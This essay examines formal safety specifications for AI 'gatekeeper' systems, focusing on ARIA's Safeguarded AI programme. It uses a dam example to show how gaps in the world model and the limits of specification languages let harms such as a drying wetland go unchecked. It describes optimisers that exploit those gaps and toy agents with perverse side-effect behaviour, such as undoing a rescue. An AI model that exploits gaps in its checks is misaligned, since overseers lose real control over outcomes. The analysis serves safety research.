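# The power of those who choose the ontology and formal language of AI safety specifications

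## How a formal safety specification works and who writes each part

A formal safety specification states which effects of an AI system are acceptable, and how probable the unacceptable ones may be, in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Some AI safety researchers want to build an AI system that examines the actions other AI systems propose and blocks any action it cannot show to meet the specification. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of early-stage research, calls such a system a gatekeeper. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for research towards one.

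A formal safety specification can cover only what the guardian system's world model represents. People choose what the model includes and what the formal language can express about it. These choices determine much of what the specification can require before anyone proposes a limit on risk, and the people who make them may not be the ones who live with the result. How much power they have depends on how the parts of the system fit together and who writes each part.

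### A dam, two villages and a wetland

Suppose an AI runs a river dam. Every day it plans its water releases for the next thirty days, and a guardian system must approve the plan before any gate opens. The upper village, on the shore of the reservoir, floods if the water rises too far, and the lower village, downstream, floods if the dam releases too much at once. The guardian system's model of the valley tracks four quantities: the level of the reservoir, the electricity delivered, drownings in the upper village and drownings in the lower village.

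The villagers also fish in a wetland next to the lower village, which dries out when the dam holds water back for too long. The model has no variable for the wetland. The engineers may have meant no harm by leaving it out, since they were thinking about floods and power.

### The parts and how they fit

The general design comes from a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can show that an AI system is dangerous but provides little evidence that it is safe, because a more thorough test might find a problem that earlier tests missed. Regulators expect the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants to provide positive evidence of safety, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for powerful AI. Their proposal has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

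The world model is a mathematical description of how actions change the world, and the guardian system uses it to predict what a plan would do. Every such model has an ontology, or vocabulary, made up of the kinds of things, properties and relations it represents. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, gives the example of a list of the kinds of entities in the world and their possible relationships. At the dam, the ontology consists of the reservoir, the power supply, the two villages and the four quantities. The model also has dynamics, which take the state of the valley at one hour and a release of water, and return the possible states an hour later.

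Any such model relies on an abstraction, which maps detailed states of the world to the coarser states the model records. A valley with a flooded wetland and a valley with a dry one can have the same four numbers, in which case the guardian system treats them as a single state. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model need not be complete, and that a more abstract one can make some rules easier to express and verify, though it may be less accurate.

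The builders also have to represent their own uncertainty in the model. They can estimate the probability of a severe storm if they have a century of records, but they may have no basis for estimating how villagers will respond to a flood siren. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty. To handle it, the builders can supply a class of models and require the guarantee to hold in every one. If three models put a plan's chance of a drowning at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in a million, the plan meets a limit of one in a million. If a fourth model puts the chance at three in a million, the guardian system blocks the plan, even if most of the engineers find that model far-fetched. Whoever chooses the models in the class therefore also decides how cautiously the dam will be run.

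A safety specification is a rule about the states of the model. People write it in a specification language, a formal language with fixed grammar and meaning. One candidate that Dalrymple and colleagues mention is probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation for stating how likely a system is to reach certain states within a certain time. A rule for the lower village could look like this:

$$P_{\le 0.000001}\,[\,F^{\le 720}\,(L \ge 1)\,]$$

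Here *L* is the number of drownings in the lower village since the plan began, *F* with its superscript means "at some point in the next 720 hours", and *P* with its subscript caps the probability. Together they mean that the chance of anyone drowning in the lower village during the thirty days must not exceed one in a million. A villager who finds this too lax or too strict can ask for a different number. But if the villager wanted to replace *L* with "hectares of wetland under water", the formula would be meaningless, because the model has no such quantity.

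A language's expressive power is the set of distinctions and conditions it can state. The ontology supplies the subject matter, and the grammar determines what a specification can say about it. For example, Dalrymple's thesis contains a sample rule that caps the probability of harm to a person who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. A language without counterfactuals cannot express that rule, even if the model contains every relevant fact about the person. The ontology and specification language together make up the representation.

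The last component, the verifier, takes a plan, the world model and the specification, and tries to show that the plan satisfies the specification in the model. In the best case it produces a proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker assurances, such as a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation. They are willing to let an untrusted AI search for a proof because checking one is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. They estimate that a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of code. If no plan passes, Dalrymple's thesis has a backup controller take over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees across a wider range of situations.

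The verifier establishes a fact about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how well that fact carries over to reality. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan that provably meets its specification for *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the dam's model goes wrong in only one hour out of a hundred thousand. Over 720 hours, the formula gives about 99.3 per cent. The remaining 0.7 per cent is about seven thousand times the risk that the specification permits, so almost all the remaining doubt about the plan comes from doubt about the model.

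Sceptics object that the world is too complicated for any model to support guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty, and that every strategy for safe AI relies on some beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This reply works well for beliefs the builders know they hold, but less well for the wetland, because they had no belief about it to write down.

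Dalrymple and colleagues also set conditions for calling a system "guaranteed safe". The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification. The specification must encode society's risk criteria, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Even with "ideally", this is still a substantive commitment, and an unusual one for a technical definition. But it applies only to risk criteria, and the definition has no similar clause about who chooses the ontology or the specification language.

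The definition requires the model to be detailed enough for the specifications that people care about, so a demand for a rule about the wetland would arguably show that the model is too coarse, and the engineers would have to add a variable. But the specification refers to the world only through the model, so the villagers would have to make their demand in ordinary speech and then get someone to act on it, and the definition gives no procedure for that.

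### Three layers and their authors

A formal safety specification is written in three layers. The bottom layer is the general modelling and specification language, which determines what sort of thing a world model or rule can be. The middle layer is the vocabulary of a particular domain, such as the dam's four quantities. The top layer contains the rules and risk thresholds, written in terms that the lower layers supply. The designers are those who choose the representation, meaning the general language and the domain vocabulary. The stakeholders are those whom the guardian system affects, and if they are invited to write anything, it is usually the rules and thresholds.

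ARIA's programme shows the division of labour unusually well because the agency issued separate calls for the different parts. The first call, *Safeguarded AI*, dated 11 April 2024, was for the language. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, spread over 10 to 16 awards, and estimated another £1.9 million for a second phase. ARIA wanted researchers to define the syntax and formal meaning of the language or languages in which other people would later write world models, specifications and proofs. They were to produce one dissertation-length definition under a single lead author. ARIA hoped that, at best, it would have an impact like that of Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970. Codd's model is the theory behind SQL and most business databases, and it has shaped record-keeping for half a century, mostly for people who don't know about it.

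The April call included a wish list of things the language might represent, from differential equations and Petri nets (diagrams of processes that share resources) to games with many players. But ARIA was unlikely to be interested in approaches with "substantial conceptual friction" with probabilistic or causal modelling. The statements it wanted people to be able to prove were mostly comparisons between the probabilities of events at different times, and it listed a richer logic of time only as something the language "may" support. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for this part of the programme lists 22 projects, 15 active and 7 closed, most of them in category theory, probability, logic and verification.

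ARIA said it started there because most of the programme depended on whether this work succeeded. The call that dealt with stakeholders came six months later. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), dated 15 October, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences, for up to 18 months from March 2025. A further £1 million would pay for a later study of the effects on society. The first open problem on its list was how to enable representative input and collective decisions about "safety specifications, acceptable risk thresholds or success conditions" in a given domain. Another was how to elicit societal risk curves, which analysts in nuclear energy and aviation use to plot the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths. The villagers could use such a curve to state how many drownings, and how often, would be too many. The usual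 curve does not cover harm to fish, but ARIA wanted researchers to extend and adapt it.

ARIA chose six teams for sociotechnical projects, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Markus Brill at Warwick works on aggregating people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberation over specifications. Three other projects deal with law-following AI, the governance of research organisations and privacy. The sixth, by Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, is about "better formal models of society". Judging by its title, it comes closest to the question of what models should represent.

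The deliberation teams started after the language teams, but while the language was still under construction, since the first language contracts ran to September 2025 and ARIA planned a second phase up to September 2026. ARIA wanted the deliberation teams' research to inform the design of the systems at an early stage. Dalrymple had even moved this work out of the machine-learning part of the programme and into the basic scaffolding, because he thought successful applications would need it. The budgets don't suggest that ARIA neglected the sociotechnical work, which was to get £4.4 million, compared with £5.4 million for the language, counting the planned second phases. However, the October call's examples of whom the deliberation teams might work with do not include the people who define the language. In those examples, the teams advise the people who build the software and interfaces, or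 test the governance of the machine-learning organisation.

The domain vocabulary lies between the two, and ARIA's plans for it were fairly open. In the first step of the April call's workflow, groups of people and AI systems together build models of whatever aspects of reality matter to the task. In his thesis, Dalrymple promised a tool that would let domain experts who are not mathematicians develop and refine models of power grids or epidemics. ARIA also wanted stakeholders to be able to "continually adjust" the specification as needs shifted and unforeseen complications appeared. Much of this depends on software, for which Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) advertised £14.2 million between February and April 2025.

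"Collectively" can mean several things, though. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page describes a team led by the start-up HASH, which interviewed more than 80 professionals in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built a library and mathematical models of their processes. This is serious consultation with people who know the work, but patients also depend on whether the drugs arrive, and ARIA's summary mentions no interviews with them. Hydrologists, grid operators and AI assistants could likewise build a model of the dam together, and debate it for months, without including any fishermen.

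### Where the programme stands

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a single organisation to adapt leading AI models to the guardian system's needs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon without the award. ARIA moved the money to the programme's tooling, which includes the language. It also dropped a planned round of applications to cyber-physical systems, such as dams, although smaller projects already under way could finish. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as an adviser.

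In the new thesis, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and turns to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is a considerable retreat from the April 2024 call, which at its most ambitious described one composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. That model would define safety for a global network of guardian systems.

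Ammann keeps one aim from the original thesis, the search for a "meta-ontology", a common framework in which people can define and combine modelling languages for particular domains, so that no one has to fix a list of things in advance. Dalrymple's example is the framework of ordinary differential equations. It lets a modeller choose whether to track fish or money, but requires that whatever she tracks change continuously according to a rule. A meta-ontology would likewise allow a variable for wetlands, but someone would still have to add it.

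The turn to cybersecurity suits formal methods because code has a comparatively well-defined set of possible behaviours. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call dated 20 May, limits its claims to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires" and excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems and physical side channels. Even within those limits, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete or rest on a list of threats that omits real attacks, and it funds an independent team to try to break what the others have proved secure. The stakeholders in this call are security specialists, operators of critical infrastructure and similar end users, whose knowledge ARIA considers essential to getting specifications right. That seems reasonable for a firewall, but this group is much smaller than the "affected publics" whose considered views specifications should reflect, according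 to Ammann's thesis.

By late November 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In early December, it was still inviting applications on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann also predicts that as AI takes over the work of proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to audit. The human labour needed for proofs is indeed falling fast. According to the May 2026 call, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. In November 2026 AI Founders' *DeepMind's Agents Wrote 6.5 Million Lines of Proof for Signal* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had machine-checked key security properties of the messaging app's compiled code in four weeks. People wrote 26,000 lines, one for every 250 that the agents wrote.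 AI Founders adds that the result does not prove Signal secure, and concludes that the scarce human work now lies in owning the specification. With comparable tools, the dam's guardian system might one day prove overnight that a thirty-day plan keeps the risk of drowning below one in a million, and approve it even though the plan dries out the wetland.

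## Harms that the world model has no variable for

A guardian system that approved this plan would be working as designed. A short argument shows that no rule stated in terms of what the model records could take the wetland into account.

### Same record, same verdict

Call everything that happens in the valley over the thirty days a course of events. The abstraction, written α, turns a course of events *h* into a record, which at the dam consists of 720 hourly readings of four numbers. A specification φ takes a record and returns a pass or a fail, so the verdict on *h* is φ(α(*h*)). Now take two courses of events that have the same record. The specification receives the same input both times and has to return the same verdict:

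$$\alpha(h_1)=\alpha(h_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\varphi(\alpha(h_1))=\varphi(\alpha(h_2))$$

The argument holds for any φ, whether its rules are strict or lax, and in any logic. It also holds for a neural network that has learned to recognise harm, if the network's only input is the records.

Actual specifications cap the probability of a bad record, so the guardian system has to judge a plan by the many courses of events that might follow from it. But if the model predicts the same records with the same probabilities under two plans, any such cap still allows both plans or neither. The same is true if the builders supply a class of models, as long as each model predicts the same probabilities under both plans.

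Suppose that water can leave the dam's turbines by either of two channels. Plan A sends it down the old river bed, which feeds the wetland. Plan B sends it through a bypass that rejoins the river further down, and the wetland dries out. Both plans release the same amount of water every hour, never enough to threaten either village. The reservoir level and the electricity output are also the same under both, and nobody drowns. The world model's records of the two plans are therefore identical, so any rule a villager could use to stop plan B would also stop plan A.

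Most pairs of plans differ in something the model does record. For example, when the dam dries out the wetland by holding water back, the reservoir rises, so the villagers could write a rule limiting how fast it may rise. That rule protects the wetland as long as drying it out also makes the reservoir rise too fast, and with a human operator it might be good enough. The bypass dries out the wetland without that rise, and an AI that searches thousands of plans is more likely than a human operator to find such exceptions.

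A more accurate model would not help either. The most ambitious world models that Dalrymple and colleagues consider come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Roughly, a model is sound if it allows for everything the real system can do, as described in the model's own terms. A proof about the four numbers would then hold for the real reservoir, power supply and villages, but a sound model can still have no variable for the wetland.

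### A missing variable, a coarse one and a merged one

In the formal argument, all such losses look alike because α always maps two different courses of events to the same record. But losses with different causes have different symptoms and need different repairs.

If the world model has no variable for something, as with the wetland, people discover the gap as soon as they try to write a rule about it. Fixing the gap requires adding a variable for the wetland, specifying how the dam's releases affect it, and finding a way to measure it.

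A variable can also be too coarse. Suppose the engineers add a wetland variable with two values, wet and dry, and count the wetland as wet if any water stands in it. The villagers can now forbid "dry". However, a wetland that has shrunk from forty hectares to one still counts as wet, so they can't write a rule that distinguishes it from a full one. The engineers could define "wet" more cautiously, as at least thirty hectares under water, and that would give the fish a good deal of protection. But then the engineers have set the threshold by defining the variable, and the villagers who write the rules can only decide whether to enforce it.

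Merged categories are harder to notice, because a rule exists and the system obeys it. If the dam's model kept a single count of drownings for the whole valley, a cap on that count would still protect each village, since neither can have more drownings than the two together. But the villagers could no longer prevent the AI from shifting all of the permitted risk onto one village. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a worse case. An AI runs a chemical plant and receives a reward for output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions give off harmless waste such as oxygen, and others give off poison. If the poisonous reaction produces fewer kilograms of waste for the same output, the penalty favours it. A heavier penalty doesn't solve this, because the AI still prefers the poisonous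 reaction until the penalty is so heavy that the plant stops running.

Coarse categories can be useful, though. Lindner and colleagues repeat a warning against describing the world too finely. For example, an AI that forecasts demand for an online shop should not model every customer separately, because it would start to base decisions on irrelevant detail. Merging things into one category does no harm if nobody would ever want to treat them differently, but the designers have to guess who might.

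### What optimisation does to the omitted thing

The argument so far shows only that nothing protects the wetland. Whether the wetland is harmed depends on the AI that draws up the plans. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens to the things a person cares about when a machine optimises an objective that leaves some of them out.

In their model the world has *L* attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so once they run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the machine a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the machine keeps raising its value for as long as it can.

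Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final. A machine could therefore dry out a wetland simply because it has a use for the water.

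Suppose the valley has nine units of water to divide among three uses: electricity (*e*), the flood reserve (*f*) and the wetland (*w*). Let the true value of a division be √*e* + √*f* + √*w*, which gives each use diminishing returns, and let the proxy be √*e* + √*f*. If the AI moves from an even split, (3, 3, 3), to (4.5, 4.5, 0), the proxy rises from 3.46 to 4.24 and the true value falls from 5.20 to 4.24. The table shows a longer series of divisions, starting with most of the water in the wetland.

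| Wetland | Electricity and reserve, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

On this route the valley benefits from the AI at first, and anyone who judged the AI by its early results would want to keep it running. Most of the damage comes at the very end, when taking the last unit of water from the wetland reduces true value by nearly four times as much as taking the two units before it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in their example of a content recommender that optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but not the diversity of content or the well-being of the community.

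The theorem does not guarantee that people end up worse off. If the wetland had started with more than eight of the nine units of water, even drying it out completely would have been an improvement by this measure. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy, by any method, drives utility below any given level. The wetland example does not meet these conditions, because the amount of water cannot fall below zero.

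Dalrymple and colleagues insist that an AI must be able to satisfy a specification completely, because this relieves the pressure to maximise. A guardian system itself maximises nothing, but the AI whose plans it checks usually has an objective of its own. Suppose that AI maximises electricity, and the specification requires at least three units in the flood reserve. The best plan that passes is (6, 3, 0), with a true value of 4.18, slightly less than the two-term proxy achieves without a guardian system. If the model had a wetland variable, the villagers could add a rule that reserves two units for the wetland. The best plan would then be (4, 3, 2), worth 5.15, almost as much as the even split. An AI that only had to reach a fixed electricity target might leave the wetland alone, but nothing would require it to.

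Later work suggests that adding the variable is not always enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. A proxy can also include every attribute but simplify how they combine. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up this point in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, with ARIA funding. They studied proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates, in a world where the attributes have upper and lower limits. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. The paper proves that for every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, there is a proxy of this kind that leads to it.

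In the valley, every division that uses all nine units lies on the frontier. A proxy of 10*e* + *f* + *w* gives the wetland a positive weight, yet its maximum is (9, 0, 0), with a true value of 3.00. That is lower than the 4.24 the valley got when the proxy ignored the wetland. So the wetland needs a variable, along with either the right weight or a rule that sets a minimum. Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist but, as they point out, do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

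If omissions do damage mainly under heavy optimisation, one remedy is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent of this kind provably ends in catastrophe, although simple or even random behaviour would be safe. To make the objective safe, its designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In the table, likewise, an AI that stopped at three units for the wetland would only have benefited the valley. But it is hard to know where to stop, because the proxy is still rising at that point.

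Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the person revise the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always includes the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. When the wetland is down to its last unit, a little extra water yields twice as much utility there as in the turbines, so the proxy should include the wetland. They prove that these revisions increase utility at every step if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react. However, the person in their model sees the whole state of the world, including the attributes the proxy leaves out, and can rewrite the proxy at will. In the valley, the fishermen would see the wetland shrink, but only the engineers could change the model.

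### Detailed enough for whom?

Defenders of the approach can reply that the model only needs enough detail for what Dalrymple and colleagues call "the safety specifications we are interested in". They can add that a model that has no variable for wetlands fails this test once people are interested in wetlands.

This standard is sensible, and it can be stated exactly. Given a list, in ordinary language, of the rules that matter, a model is detailed enough if it distinguishes any two courses of events that some rule on the list would treat differently. The four numbers are enough if the list contains only the engineers' rules about floods and power, but not if it also contains the fishermen's rule. The standard therefore can't be applied until someone decides whose rules go on the list, and "we" could mean the engineers, the company that owns the dam, a regulator or everyone in the valley.

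The requirement also has a circular reading. If the model needs to cover only effects relevant to a specification already written in its vocabulary, the wetland is irrelevant by construction and the dam's model passes. Dalrymple and colleagues presumably mean specifications that people want and have not yet formalised. On that reading, the designers have to ask people what they want before settling the vocabulary. They also have to stop asking at some point, because every added variable takes effort to measure and makes proofs harder, and any usable model leaves out nearly everything.

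### Wider margins of error

Another reply is that engineers who are unsure how the valley works can require a plan to pass in a wider range of models. That makes the guardian system more careful about drownings.

However, the rule still covers only drownings, and the model can't include a range of values for a variable it doesn't have. The added caution can even make things worse, because a guardian system with more uncertainty about what the lower village can withstand will require smaller releases, which dry out the wetland.

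The range could include a model in which the wetland exists and soaks up floodwater. In that model, drying out the wetland would raise the risk of drowning, so the guardian system might block the plan. This would protect the wetland, but only as a flood defence, and the protection would lapse if a concrete wall would work as well. The run-time monitoring in ARIA's current thesis, which would compare incoming observations with the model and flag anomalies, has a similar limit. A dying wetland would trigger an alarm only if it changed something that the sensors measure and the model predicts.

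### Doing nothing as the standard

The remaining reply is that a rule could limit how much an AI changes the world, compared with what would have happened had it done nothing, instead of listing harms. Dalrymple's sample rule about people who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing partly does this, but it still requires the model to represent the harm. A general penalty for side effects goes further because it applies whether or not a change is harmful.

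Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices in designing such a penalty: the baseline with which to compare the current state, and the measure of deviation from it. Their own measure depends on which states the agent can still reach:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the baseline, and *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to another state *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum adds up the losses over the set *S* of all states. An agent that breaks a vase loses access to every state with an intact vase and is penalized for each.

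Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, a box stood between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. The agent took the shortest route without a penalty and the longer one with the new measure, although its reward had no term for boxes. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed this test because it penalised every irreversible change equally, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred.

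So a side-effect penalty can protect things that no rule names. If the dam's model had a wetland variable, the penalty could protect the wetland even if no fisherman attended a meeting about the rules. But the set *S* contains only the model's states. The grid world's state included the box's position, but the dam's model has no wetland variable, so plans A and B produce the same states in it. They are therefore equally far from any baseline and incur the same penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell faced the same problem. They proved that suitably chosen proxy gains are true gains if a machine holds every unmentioned attribute constant, but conceded that it is hard to avoid affecting "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

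The choice of baseline can cause problems even when the world model contains the thing at risk. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent may try to stop the world from changing. In one grid world, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo the good it has done. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a belt, then put the vase back to break because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues removed both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step and projecting the consequences forward.

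That still assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The crash would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem, and operating a dam is such a task. If doing nothing means leaving the gates shut, the reservoir rises towards the upper village and the wetland dries out. A plan that dries out the wetland is then no worse for it than the baseline, so the plan incurs no penalty for that damage, even if the model tracks every hectare. Someone has to choose the baseline, and the engineers could instead use last year's releases, which the fishermen might well prefer.

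Someone also has to decide how much each change matters. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a sensitive environment almost any action changes a great deal. A heavy penalty then keeps the AI from acting, while a light one may fail to distinguish a slight change in the weather from a hurricane. They conclude that a penalty needs some notion of which changes are bad, and that specifying this notion is still an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. Because the full sum is impractical outside toy examples, they also suggest summing over representative states instead. If the engineers chose states that represent the range of reservoir levels and power output, the penalty could again miss the wetland, even if the wetland had its own variable.

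## Values that the specification language cannot state

Suppose the engineers add every variable that anyone in the valley asks for, in as much detail as people want. The villagers may still be unable to write the rule they have in mind, because the grammar of the specification language cannot express it using those variables. Which rules they cannot write depends on the language the designers chose, and even some quite ordinary demands can be expressed in one standard language but not in another.

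### What happens and what could happen

Most of the candidates are temporal logics, which add operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". They describe runs, each of which is one complete history of the valley, hour by hour, as the model records it. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "at every hour from now on", F means "at some hour from now on", and other operators mean "next" and "until". If *r* means that the river is in its original state, F *r* is true of a run in which the river is in that state at some point, and G F *r* is true of a run in which it keeps returning to that state. A system satisfies an LTL formula if the formula is true of every run the system allows.

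Suppose the villagers will let the dam change the river, as long as it always stays possible to restore it. They don't insist that anyone restore it, so G F *r* is too strong. No other LTL formula works either. To see why, compare two valleys where the old river bed has run dry. People can reopen the channel in the first whenever they like, but someone has filled the channel in the second with concrete. The villagers want a rule that the first valley passes and the second fails. A valley satisfies an LTL formula only if the formula is true of all its possible runs. The run in which the bed stays dry forever is possible in the first valley, and it is the only possible run in the second. The second valley therefore satisfies every LTL formula that the first does.

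Computation tree logic (CTL) can state this rule because it treats the future as a branching tree. Each operator about time comes with a quantifier, either A for "on every branch" or E for "on some branch":

$$AG\,EF\,r$$

On every branch, at every hour, some continuation leads to *r*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss an instruction of the same form, that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, and point out that LTL can only describe what in fact occurs. PCTL, the language of the rule about drownings, descends from CTL. In a finite model it can state the villagers' rule too, with "probability above zero" in place of "on some branch".

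The model also has to contain the right branches. If the AI's plan settles every movement of the gates, the only branches come from the weather, and EF *r* means only that the weather might restore the river. The villagers want to say that they could decide to restore it, so the model must include their possible decisions. They should also add a deadline and a budget, because a branch satisfies EF *r* however long the restoration takes and however much it costs.

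### Comparing the risks of two villages

The villages might also agree that neither should bear more of the danger than the other. PCTL cannot express this, because it only compares a probability with a fixed number. A specification can cap each village's risk at one in a million, but a plan that puts a risk of 0.9 in a million on the lower village and almost none on the upper one satisfies both caps.

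No PCTL formula can require two villages to face equal risks of a drowning. Suppose a model has three outcomes: a drowning in the upper village, with probability *x*; a drowning in the lower village, with probability *y*; or no drowning. A PCTL formula can only compare *x*, *y* and combinations such as *x* + *y* or 1 − *x* with the finitely many numbers it contains. We can therefore choose equal values of *x* and *y* for which none of these quantities exactly matches any of those numbers. Raising *y* very slightly then changes none of the comparisons, so the formula gives the same verdict even though the risks are no longer equal.

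The villagers could approximate equal risk with a long formula that divides the range from zero to one in a million into ten bands and requires both risks to fall in the same band. The risks could then differ by at most 0.1 in a million. But the formula would reject a plan with risks of 0.39 and 0.41 in a million, which is fairer than many plans it accepts. Narrower bands allow less inequality, but they require more clauses and reject more plans whose nearly equal risks fall in different bands.

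A language that can compare two probabilities directly doesn't have this problem. The linear inequalities between probabilities that ARIA's April 2024 call asked for are enough:

$$-10^{-7}\;\le\;\Pr(U_{720}\ge 1)-\Pr(L_{720}\ge 1)\;\le\;10^{-7}$$

Here *U* is the upper village's counterpart to *L*, and the subscript gives the hour. The villagers should also keep their caps, since a plan can equalise the risks by endangering the safer village. Linear inequalities cannot require the villages' disasters to be independent, which the villagers might want so that they could count on each other for help. Independence requires the probability of both disasters to equal the product of their separate probabilities, and a product is not linear.

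### Rules about more than one run

Suppose the dam's AI has a list of households that depend on electric medical equipment, so that it can reconnect them first after a power cut. The dam publishes its water releases, and nobody should be able to work out from them who is on the list. Checking this requires comparing runs with different lists, because a single run can't show whether the releases reveal who is on the list.

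In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" for rules that relate several runs of a system, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). LTL cannot state the rule about the list, as an example with one household and three dams shows. The first dam always releases a lot of water at night and the second always releases little, so neither reveals whether the household is on the list. The third reveals it by releasing a lot if the household is on the list and little if it is not. Each run of the third dam is also a possible run of one of the first two, so the third satisfies every LTL formula that the first two both satisfy. CTL cannot state the rule either, because it too refers to only one path at a time, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains.

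HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) defines, solves this by giving runs names:

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'.\;\;G(\text{weather}_{\pi}=\text{weather}_{\pi'})\;\rightarrow\;G(\text{release}_{\pi}=\text{release}_{\pi'})$$

Any two runs with the same weather must have the same releases, whatever the list contains. Much of anti-discrimination law has a similar form. Forbidding an AI from treating people differently because of their religion means requiring it to treat a person the same way in any two runs that differ only in that person's religion. The designers of a guardian system might think of hyperproperties as a specialist topic in computer security and leave them out of the specification language, which then could not state a rule that many citizens would consider basic.

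*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* reports that HyperLTL and epistemic temporal logic, which describes what observers know over time, can each express properties that the other cannot.

### What a score can express

The most common language for an AI's objectives is much simpler than any of these logics. A Markov reward function gives each step a number based only on the current state, the action and the next state, and the AI maximises the expected total, usually with less weight on later steps. Dalrymple and colleagues treat bounded reward functions as a special case of safety specifications. Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning preferences from data also try to fit a Markov reward function, so whatever a villager says they want is turned into a number for each step.

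In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward function can express. They considered three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. A policy specifies what to do in each state. For all three meanings, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward function works.

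In their main counterexample, an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. The dam could easily face such a task. Suppose it releases water every morning and every evening, through either the old river bed or the bypass, and the fishermen and farmers have agreed that exactly one of the two releases goes down the old bed. Let the morning release earn *m* through the bed and *m′* through the bypass, and let the evening release earn *e* through the bed and *e′* through the bypass. The acceptable days earn *m* + *e′* and *m′* + *e*, and the unacceptable ones earn *m* + *e* and *m′* + *e′*. The rewards of the two acceptable days add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable days, so the acceptable days cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

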